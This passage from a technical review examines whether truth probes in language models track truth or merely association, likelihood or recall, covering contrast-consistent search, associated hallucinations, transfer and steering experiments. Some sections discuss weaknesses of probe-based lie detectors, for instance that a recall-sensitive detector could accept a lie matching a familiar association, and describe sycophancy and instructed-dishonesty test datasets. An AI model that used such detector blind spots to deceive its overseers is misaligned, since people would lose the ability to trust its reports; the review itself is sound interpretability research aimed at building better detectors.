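Such combinations could also mislead supervised probes. A probe trained only on statements about geography can't distinguish truth from the exclusive-or of truth and "is about geography", so it may fail on other topics. But many probes do transfer to new topics. Shah explained this by proposing that models represent basic features more strongly than arbitrary combinations of them. Marks's plots support this. The presence of "not" dominated the largest component of variation and the speaker's name dominated the third, while the exclusive-or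 of the two became visible only from about the sixth. CCS is more exposed to the problem because normalisation removes the strongest feature that changes within a pair.

Marks's finding also affects how to interpret the negation tests. A linear probe could succeed on both affirmative and negated statements by detecting the exclusive-or of association and "not" instead of truth, and this explanation is more plausible if models routinely form exclusive-ors.

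### Why the method might find association

Farquhar and colleagues inserted features into the prompt, so their experiments don't test associations learned from the training text. But a probe that tracks such associations can also satisfy the loss, more easily with some kinds of contrast pair than with others.

In the pair "Between France and Japan, Paris is in France" and "Between France and Japan, Paris is in Japan", only the true text ends with a word strongly associated with "Paris". A probe that detects association would therefore give the two texts opposite scores. Normalisation would not prevent this, because across many cities the associated country is sometimes the first option and sometimes the second. Film reviews raise a similar problem, since "positive" is closely associated with words such as "great" and "awesome".

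Pairs with "Yes" and "No", or with and without "not", offer more protection against mistaking association for truth. Both texts contain "Paris" and "France", so the consistency loss penalises a probe that reads only the association between the names. But the probe could still read an exclusive-or of association and answer, marking "Yes" as correct when the names are strongly associated and "No" as correct when they aren't.

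Questions with a tempting wrong answer would show whether a probe reads association or truth, but only to someone who knows the right answer. For "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", a probe that reads association might assign 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No", while a truth probe might do the reverse. The CCS loss is 0.01 for both, so it can't distinguish them, whereas a loss computed with labels would penalise the association probe.

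Schouten and Bloem found a naturally occurring confound of this kind in COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another. CCS usually did little better than chance on this dataset in Llama-2-7B. The direction that best satisfied the consistency requirement separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones. The second-best direction identified the plausible answer with 70% accuracy.

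### Later versions and added constraints

Schouten and Bloem found these directions with a revised method. Before revising it, they trained probes with each loss separately on five datasets where CCS worked well. Accuracy was 81 to 100% with the confidence loss alone, but only 60 to 70% with the consistency loss alone. A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, which satisfies the consistency loss but is uninformative. The confidence loss penalizes such directions and favors those with the most variation.

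Their revision combines both aims in one score. For a direction θ of length 1, it is

score(θ) = −2 Σ (θ · x⁺)(θ · x⁻)

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the activations of the two texts and the sum runs over all pairs. A pair with projections of 2 and −2 adds 8 to the score, while one with 0.1 and −0.1 adds only 0.02, although the consistency loss is zero for both. Maximising this score is a standard matrix problem, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. The solution also ranks all other directions. If several have high scores, the pairs probably differ in more than one feature, and the researcher should find out what each direction represents.

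A version of the contrast-pair method that looks for several features found three perpendicular directions when applied to affirmative and negated statements about cities. The first separated true statements from false ones. The second, which may represent association, matched the polarity-sensitive direction from *Truth is Universal*. The third detected the word "not".

Other successors add constraints. According to Schouten and Bloem, Nora Belrose and colleagues (2024) required a probe to give similar results for paraphrases, and Walter Laurito and colleagues (2024) normalised activations within clusters. Clustering could solve the "Banana" problem, but only if the clusters match the unwanted feature. In a cluster of texts that all end in "Banana", y × d equals y, so normalising the two answers separately removes y × d. Requiring agreement between paraphrases helps when a probe is sensitive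 to wording, but it does little about association, because "Paris" and "France" remain associated however the sentence is phrased.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that adding logical constraints won't isolate truth, because other properties can satisfy them too. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is "false or not commonly believed" also add up to 1. The same holds if any other property replaces "commonly believed". Checking consistency can therefore rule out a probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, but it can't show that a consistent probe detects truth.

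Burns answered this kind of objection by arguing that if only a few features in a model behave like truth, researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a model predicting internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs could be consistent. In an online summary, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues gave a probability of over 95% that CCS would not directly help with alignment strategies, and 70% that the same is true of consistency-based methods without labels in general.

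More recent work has not found a dependable alternative. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to stress-test methods that work without labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of generalising to hard ones. Ensembles and combinations of the two approaches sometimes did better, but no technique performed reliably on all three challenges.

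## Evidence from statements where truth, likelihood and recall come apart

No training method, with or without labels, can separate truth from a property that always accompanies it in the data. Researchers therefore look for statements that have one without the other. Many negated statements, for example, are true but improbable. Researchers can also use a model's own mistakes, since a model can recall a wrong answer in much the same way as a right one.

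### A probe trained on likelihood

A truth probe could easily pick up a statement's likelihood instead of its truth. For affirmative statements about cities and Spanish words, LLaMA-2-70B generally assigns higher likelihood to true statements than to false ones, but for the negated versions it tends to do the reverse. A probe that measured only likelihood would therefore appear to detect truth in the affirmative statements but would tend to score false negated statements above true ones.

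Marks and Tegmark trained such probes on 10,000 passages generated by LLaMA-13B. Each passage was up to 100 tokens long and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. They trained the probes to distinguish the two kinds of ending, then tested them on true and false statements. The probes were accurate on the affirmative statements about Spanish words, but worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable.

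A probe that classifies both affirmative and negated statements correctly must therefore measure something besides likelihood. The result is weaker evidence about association, because inserting "not" reverses truth's relationship to both likelihood and association. It also doesn't show that a probe tested only on affirmative statements measures something besides likelihood. Some tests of lie detectors reverse likelihood differently, by using a context in which false statements are expected. Adding the likelihood direction to the activations changed the model's true-or-false answers, which remains puzzling because the direction classified statements poorly.

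### Common belief

A probe that doesn't rely on likelihood could still be detecting common belief rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark's statements can't separate the two because they are uncontroversial. The probe could also be detecting familiarity, which is how much of the model's training data covers a subject or uses similar wording.

Claims that people once believed can help separate truth from likelihood, because they are false but common in older writing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that historical figures would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They trained probes on Marks and Tegmark's data and scaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. In a version of Llama 3.3 70B fine-tuned to speak as these figures, the once-believed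 falsehoods averaged 0.43, while true statements that the figures would also have accepted averaged 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the falsehoods' average by only 0.05, which implies an average of about 0.38 beforehand.

The probes therefore score discarded theories below truths but well above ordinary falsehoods. "Aether" and "light waves" often occur together, so a probe that partly measures association could produce this pattern. Differences in wording or topic between these statements and the ones used to set the scale could also contribute. People now reject these theories, so the comparison can't separate truth from present-day belief. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, rather than belief.

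### When association produces the wrong answer

Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for many years, so the two names often occur together. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this an associated hallucination, an error caused by the wrong answer's strong link to the subject. Their matching example of a correct answer, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also an error of this kind, because he taught law there but did not study there. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer has no such link. A model with no information about a person might give "Portland" as their birthplace because it is a plausible city.

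Cheang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 Wikidata facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They had the models complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and separated the right answers from the wrong ones. To divide the wrong ones further, they reran each prompt while blocking attention to the person's name, so that the model could not use what it had learned about that person. If the model's predictions changed a lot, the original answer had depended on the name.

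They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions with the name, P, and without it, Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P log(P/M) over all possible next tokens. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of predictions have nothing in common. If there are only two possible answers and blocking the name moves the probability of one answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53. A move from 0.6 to 0.5 gives a divergence of only 0.007. Cheang and colleagues classed an error as associated if its divergence was higher than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

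| Class | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. Cheang and colleagues grouped people by how often readers visit their Wikipedia pages and found that associated errors were more common for well-known people. For the least popular group, LLaMA answered correctly 5% of the time and made associated errors 1% of the time. For the most popular group, the figures were 52% and 14%, so associated errors accounted for 29% of LLaMA's errors in that group.

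### Similar activations, poor detection

Inside LLaMA, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The activations at the person's name had about the same average length for both, but were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors. At the end of the prompt, in layer 25, the average cosine similarity between activations was about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, but 0.5 among unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute the higher similarity to weak information flow from the name, which leaves the activations dominated by the wording the prompts share.

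Cheang and colleagues also used the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well two groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1. The coefficient was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. Overlapping groups can still differ along a single direction, as true and false statements do along truth directions that account for only about 1% of the variation in activations. Training a detector is therefore a stronger test. For each type of error, they trained detectors on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, then tested them on 200 of each.

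| Information used by the detector | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

These figures are for LLaMA. In Mistral, the AUROC was 0.46 to 0.63 for associated errors and 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Poor transfer can't explain the low figures, because the detectors were trained on the same type of error they were tested on.

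Training the model to refuse was just as uneven. After LLaMA was trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it hardly distinguished between these two groups. When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

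### Does the labelling create the similarity?

Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because blocking the name strongly changed the model's predictions, as it does for correct answers. The similar flow of information from the name in both cases is therefore unsurprising. They acknowledge this, but they also corrupted the activations at the name and at the last token. Both kinds of corruption had large effects on associated errors and correct answers, which they regard as independent confirmation.

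The reply is only partly convincing. Information about the name reaches the answer mainly through attention, so if blocking attention to the name changes a prediction, corrupting the activations at the name should usually change it too. The popularity figures are better evidence because they come from outside the model and were not used in the labelling.

The detection results are also harder to dismiss. The probes were trained on correctness labels and could use any direction in the activations. Selecting errors that depend strongly on the name removes one cue that usually goes with correctness, but it would leave a separate truth signal intact. The low AUROC for these errors suggests that the probes could find little of such a signal. The high AUROC for unassociated errors owes more to the labelling, because Cheang and colleagues picked these errors for their weak dependence on the name,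 which a probe can detect.

The threshold also put all the associated errors above the average divergence of the correct answers, while many of the correct answers must lie below it. Suppose half the correct answers do, and the rest have divergences similar to those of the associated errors. Divergence alone would then distinguish associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A probe's score of 0.69 could therefore reflect how strongly an answer depends on the name, so it isn't good evidence of even a weak truth signal.

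The study covers only four relations, all about people, and two fairly small models. A larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, might more reliably distinguish where someone lived from where they were born.

### How much of the signal comes from outside the model

Page views alone gave an AUROC of 0.87 for unassociated errors, not far below the best probe's 0.93. The probe may therefore largely be detecting whether the person is well known. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem with questions about recent events. If a model gets most older questions right and all questions about events after its training wrong, a probe can predict errors by detecting a recent year in the question. The paper proposes adding obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, and comparing the probe with a classifier given only features of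 the question, such as its length, topic and keywords. Only the probe's improvement over this classifier counts as evidence about the model's internal state.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested a more demanding baseline on cybersecurity questions. It combines the question, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. In one task, models had to give the catalogue number of a known attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it included a number that did not exist. Adding activations to the baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for Llama-3.1-8B. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.039 when the baseline included the model's full response.

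The gain on catalogue numbers is tiny partly because the task is easy. In Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier given only the numbers reached an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for improvement. Without a baseline, though, a probe on this task would have seemed to reveal a great deal about the model's knowledge.

### Sincere errors and lie detection

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether its answer is true. This is a serious problem for detecting errors, but it has different implications for detecting lies, because a lie contradicts what the model treats as true, regardless of the facts.

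| Answer about a birthplace | What the model holds true | Should an error detector flag it? | Should a lie detector flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chicago" for Obama, given sincerely | Chicago | yes | no |
| "Portland" for an unknown person, as a guess | nothing definite | yes | no |
| "Chicago" for Obama, given to mislead | Honolulu | yes | yes |
| "Honolulu" for Obama, given to mislead | Chicago | no | yes |

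If all the errors in the experiment were sincere mistakes or guesses, an ideal lie detector would have an AUROC of 0.5 on both associated and unassociated errors, since there would be no lies to find. The detector's failure to flag associated errors would then be correct, and its AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors would be a fault, because it would raise false alarms whenever a model guessed.

Whether an associated error is sincere depends on what the model does in other contexts. The false claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted by fine-tuning are probably sincere errors, and truth probes classified most of them as true. Associated errors share some characteristics with these implanted claims. When LLaMA made associated errors, its predictions were concentrated on a few answers, as they were for correct recall, and the consistency of its repeated answers only weakly distinguished these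 errors from correct recall, with an AUROC of 0.62.

But a model can also give a wrong answer when it has the right one available. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Hadas Orgad and colleagues that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a different one. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports tests in which models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates. The models also answered separate questions about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. In 61% of the errors made by one configuration of Claude, it had answered both of these separate questions correctly. A truth probe that accepted such errors as true would be failing at its task, even if the errors were not lies.

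Asking the question again in different ways could help separate these cases. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used 30 paraphrases and varied the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they treated the knowledge as accessible and called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. About ten paraphrases were enough to make the labels fairly stable.

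Their rule for counting an answer as accessible is lenient, however. For the median question that passed, a Gemma model answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and a Llama model 13%. A model that is right this rarely may be choosing among several candidates without representing any of them as true. Likewise, a confabulation could be a firm false belief or a guess about something the model never learned. A better rule for testing truth probes would require the same answer to most paraphrases of a question. Researchers could then separate associated errors that the model consistently maintains from those it usually corrects, and expect a truth probe to reject only the latter.

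*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what the ordinary assistant says consistently across five sampled answers when it has no incentive to lie. It discards questions where this belief differs from the facts, which keeps sincere errors out of the test. But since the facts and the model's belief agree on every remaining question, the test can't show which of them a probe tracks.

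The detectors in Cheang and colleagues' study also worked at an earlier stage than most truth probes, which are applied to complete statements. The study focuses on the name and the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. A model might recall "Chicago" at that point and still represent the finished sentence "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" as false.

Their results suggest a weakness to look for in lie detectors. A model that represents Honolulu as Obama's birthplace could lie by saying "Chicago" or "Lima". A detector that responds to recall may flag "Lima" but accept "Chicago", whereas one that reads the model's representation of truth should flag both.

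### Unfamiliar wording

A model may also be worse at judging a familiar fact when the wording is unfamiliar. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) rewrote true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They tested ten models on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's. They retrained the probes on each rewritten version, so poor results can't be explained by probes that fit only the original wording.

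They estimated how unfamiliar a statement was from its perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)]

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the tokens a probability of 1 in 20 on average (using the geometric mean). For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that statements with high perplexity contained word sequences that were rarer in that text.

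In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC on the simple statements started at 0.96 or above and declined as perplexity rose. Asking the model directly whether each statement was true gave a steeper decline, with a slope of −0.64 compared with −0.43 for the linear probe. The decline was no smaller for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. It was also not reliably smaller for more familiar topics, as performance on some history questions fell sharply even though their original wording had low perplexity.

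Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training text when they determine truth. This doesn't fit a simple association account well, because reordering the words of a sentence leaves the same names in it. Typos, however, can break up a name so that the model no longer recognises it. A truth probe should become less accurate if the model itself can't distinguish true garbled statements from false ones, and the decline in the accuracy of the 8B model's direct answers suggests that it couldn't.

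Results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 are harder to explain this way. The nonlinear probe's performance declined much more steeply than in smaller versions, while the model's direct answers were slightly more robust. Perhaps the larger model still had the information, but not at the last token of the statement, where Haller and colleagues probed. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-70B collects information about a statement at its final punctuation mark when the statement is about cities, but not when it is about Spanish words.

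Negation hardly affected the nonlinear probe, which Haller and colleagues interpret as a sign that the underlying representation is robust to it. But a probe retrained on negated statements can succeed by using association with the sign reversed, so the result shows that true and false negated statements remain separable without showing that the model represents their truth. Translation, by contrast, reduced the AUROC considerably. It barely changed perplexity, so unfamiliarity as measured by perplexity can't account for the whole decline.

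### Fictional and invented statements

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, varied the familiarity of the subject instead of the wording. They used statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", while others contained invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They tested 21 models on statements about cities, medical treatments and word definitions.

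Dies and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others. They then relabelled a group of fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and measured the retraction rate, which is the share of truths accepted by the original probe that the new one rejected. The median rates stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medical treatments and 0.08 for definitions. Relabelling invented statements often caused at least as many retractions as relabelling fictional ones, although the differences were small and the order varied.

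The effects on the models' answers were much larger. Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements in the prompt, then asked the models whether a factually true statement was true, false or neither. For statements about cities, the median retraction rate was just over 0.5 after invented statements and 0.27 after fictional ones.

The two tests measure different things, so this comparison doesn't establish that the internal representation of truth is stable while the output is not. Retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it shows how far the probe's boundary moves to fit new labels. The retraction rate counts only truths that the probe stops accepting, so a probe that classified every statement as true would have a rate of zero. The prompts do affect the activations, but a hundred claims about nonexistent places may also change how the model interprets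 the question. A more informative experiment would apply the original probe to activations recorded after those prompts. If its scores for real truths stayed high while the model rejected them, the context would have changed the answers without changing what the probe measures as truth.

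## Evidence from transfer to other tasks and from intervention

A probe that works on statements unlike its training data is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of that data, so researchers fit a probe on one task and test it on another. They also change a model's activations along the probe's direction to see whether the model's answers change. Both experiments can succeed with a direction that represents association rather than truth, so how strongly they support a truth interpretation depends largely on the statements used in the test.

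### What transfer can rule out

Truth and association coincide in affirmative statements about cities and in statements such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". If a model represented association but not truth, a probe fitted to the cities would still transfer perfectly to the translations. Testing a probe on a new topic therefore doesn't rule out the confound when both topics share it.

Association doesn't predict truth in the number comparisons, because Marks and Tegmark included every pair of numbers in both orders. Putting weight on association therefore wouldn't help a probe fit them, so if the probe also classifies the translations accurately, the two tasks must have some other feature in common. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes fitted to "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified the translations with over 95% accuracy. This held for all three fitting methods, including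 contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels.

The common feature could still be likelihood, since true translations are much more probable than false ones, and the same may hold for comparisons. A result from Poulis and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They fitted probes to one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", with wrong answers off by at most 10. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on three factual tasks: affirmative statements about cities, negated ones, and pairs joined with "and". Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the probes must have scored at least about 0.87 on the negated statements. A probe that had learned association or likelihood from the sums should have scored below 0.5 on those statements. The sums and the negated statements seem to share something closer to truth, such as whether a claim, as worded, agrees with what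 the model recalls or calculates.

Training probes on statements together with their opposites also improves transfer. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones, the probes improved mainly on negated translations, as expected if association cancels out when a probe is trained on both kinds of statement. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved average accuracy, although most of the test statements did not resemble comparisons. Here the feature that cancels out may be whether the first number is larger.

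### Where transfer fails

Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred poorly to statements that required the model to keep track of intermediate results. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe fitted to lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the correct count that the first probe missed. With two cities, a model can simply check each one, and performance began to decline at three. Similarly, probes fitted to two-step arithmetic scored below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the decline.

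Instructions change the direction too. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the fitted directions were almost perpendicular to those fitted without the instruction, whereas differently worded instructions gave similar directions. Transfer from one-step sums to the three factual tasks rose to an average AUROC of 1.0, and transfer from two-step calculations rose to 0.96. But these probes used the activation just before the model's reply, so they may have detected a "yes" or "true" that the model was about to produce. Such a probe could fail when the model is about to lie. The result for sums without instructions doesn't have this weakness.

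*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, using seven sets of questions that covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Its probes predicted whether a model's own answer was correct, not whether a supplied statement was true. A probe could do this partly by recognising difficult questions, and the signs of difficulty may differ between algebra and biology.

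Azizian and colleagues found that probes in Qwen 2.5 7B transferred between three sets of factual questions but mostly failed on other tasks. A probe fitted to six tasks was not reliable on the seventh, nor was the best weighted combination of the other six tasks' probe directions. A more flexible system of 16 small neural networks did no better. When they raised the threshold for accepting an answer, the strictest version accepted only 9% of incorrect answers, but it also accepted only 24% of correct ones.

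However, "orthogonal" overstates the geometric result. Most cosines between the probes were below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Azizian and colleagues also fitted sparse probes, which use only a few of the 3,584 dimensions, and found that probes for different tasks used almost entirely different ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sparse probe may use any of several dimensions that carry the same information.

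*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a direction can transfer well to another task even when its cosine with that task's own direction is low. Each direction was the average difference between the model's representations of right and wrong answers, computed from about 50 questions per task. Across five models, the cosine between any two of the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA was at most 0.31. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet choosing biology answers with the science direction was 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most probable answer. The biology direction gave no improvement, probably because it was fitted to a small, noisy sample. Noise in one direction can make two directions look unrelated even if the model represents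 both tasks in the same way.

The science direction was 11 to 27 points worse than the model's own probabilities on HellaSwag, a test of which sentence continues a passage most naturally. So the direction doesn't simply represent how natural a text sounds.

### General and specific directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile these results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has truth directions of varying generality, some shared across many domains and others specific to one. They built datasets of definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes fitted to any one of these datasets generally worked on the other four.

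They also propose a better measure of similarity between two probes. Activations vary along few directions, so most of a probe's weights have almost no effect on its scores but still affect the cosine. Ying and colleagues weight the comparison by the covariance Σ of the activations in the test data:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √[(w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂)]

Suppose activations consist of three numbers and only the first varies from statement to statement. The probes (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have an ordinary cosine of 0.1, but they rank every statement identically and their weighted cosine is 1. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test domain's own probe is almost perfect, any probe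 whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's scores must also do well. The weighted cosine describes transfer accurately but doesn't explain why two domains share a direction.

The five kinds of probe did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two datasets about lying. One dataset tests sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie. But a switch could also be a sincere change of mind, which a truth probe should not flag.

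In the other dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements are labeled as lies because they go against this instruction, so the labels measure disobedience rather than lying. A probe that responds only to truth should have an AUROC near 0 on these labels, and one that responds only to compliance should have an AUROC near 1. A result close to 0.5 could mean that the probes respond to both, or that the prompt disrupts the signal they use.

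A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists, but joint training could also produce such a probe by adding together a separate, perpendicular direction for each domain, without any shared representation of truth. Azizian and colleagues found that training one probe on all seven of their tasks gave about the same results as adding the weights of seven separate probes. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues also had to treat true statements as lies when the prompt called for dishonesty, so it can't be measuring factual truth alone. Transfer between the five original domains is better evidence of a shared direction, because those probes were tested on domains they hadn't been trained on.

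Post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, appears to separate sycophancy from factual truth in the models' representations. Probes fitted to four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. A probe validated on a base model may therefore need new tests after post-training.

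### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most truth probes rest on the assumption that "more true" means "less false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this assumption on 16 models by adding statements about invented entities, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often confidently classified these as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore fitted one direction to separate true statements from all others, another for false statements, and a third for those that were neither.

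The "true" and "false" directions were far from opposite. Their effective rank was 1.93; it would be close to 1 if they lay on one axis and 2 if they were perpendicular. Under the usual definition of effective rank, this corresponds to a cosine of roughly −0.5.

A single truth axis can produce the same figure. Suppose the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average invented one at (0, √3), which makes all three equally far apart. The direction from the other two groups to the true one is (1.5, −0.87), and the direction to the false one is (−1.5, −0.87). Their cosine is −0.5, even though the first coordinate alone separates true from false. The result therefore shows that statements about invented entities lie off the line between true and false, not that truth and falsehood lack a common axis. The direction for invented statements may represent unfamiliar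 names rather than the absence of a truth value. A lie detector still needs to allow for such statements, since a model may generate statements about things it has no information on.

### Changing the activations

Before steering a model, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to look for the activations that affect its judgement. The model read two statements labelled true or false, then had to label a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", which made the statement true. They saved the activations from the second prompt and inserted them one at a time into the first. If an insertion made "TRUE" more probable relative to "FALSE", that activation affected the answer.

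In LLaMA-2-13B, the activations mattered at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. Those at the name presumably represent which city it is, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer. Marks and Tegmark therefore expected the activations at the statement's last word and full stop to represent whether the whole statement was true, and tried shifting them along each probe's direction.

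They measured success with the normalised indirect effect (NIE). Let D be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". For false statements pushed towards truth,

NIE = [D(false, pushed) − D(false)] / [D(true) − D(false)]

If D averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, the gap is 1.6. A push that raises D to 0.56 for the false statements closes 1.36 of that gap, so its NIE is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An NIE of 0 means the push has no effect, and 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones. The same formula, with true and false swapped, applies to pushing true statements towards falsehood.

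| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds, difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
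| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The fifth row casts doubt on the claim that steering identifies a truth direction. The likelihood direction shown there classified true and false statements poorly, yet in the 13B model it achieved most of the effect of the best truth direction when pushing false statements towards truth. Marks and Tegmark leave this open, but suggest that the choice of test statements may be responsible. All the interventions used affirmative statements about Spanish translations, for which truth and likelihood are closely correlated. If the model relies partly on likelihood or association to judge such statements, shifting its activations along either direction should change its answers.

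A high NIE therefore shows that a direction affects the model's judgement, not that it represents truth. The evidence that it represents truth is how far its NIE exceeds that of the likelihood direction, and this margin is small in one column (0.85 against 0.70) but large in another (0.95 against 0.27). Steering on negated statements would be a fairer test, since making "carne" and "meat" seem better matched should make "'carne' does not mean 'meat'" look more false. Ravfogel and colleagues' steering of Llama-3-8B has the same limitation.

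Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used a different measure, which compares the effect of steering on the correct next word with its effect on a random word of the same length. This rules out the possibility that steering only makes all words more probable. But in an affirmative statement, the correct word is also the associated one, so steering along an association direction could produce the same result.

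### Good probes are often poor steering directions

The table also shows that logistic regression steers the 13B model poorly, although it classifies the translations about as well as difference in means. This is partly because its push is usually shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push to raise the probe's score from that of the average false statement to that of the average true one. The push for difference in means is therefore the whole difference between the two averages, while the push for logistic regression is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction.

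Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a fairer comparison by holding side effects equal. They adjusted every push until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole series of directions:

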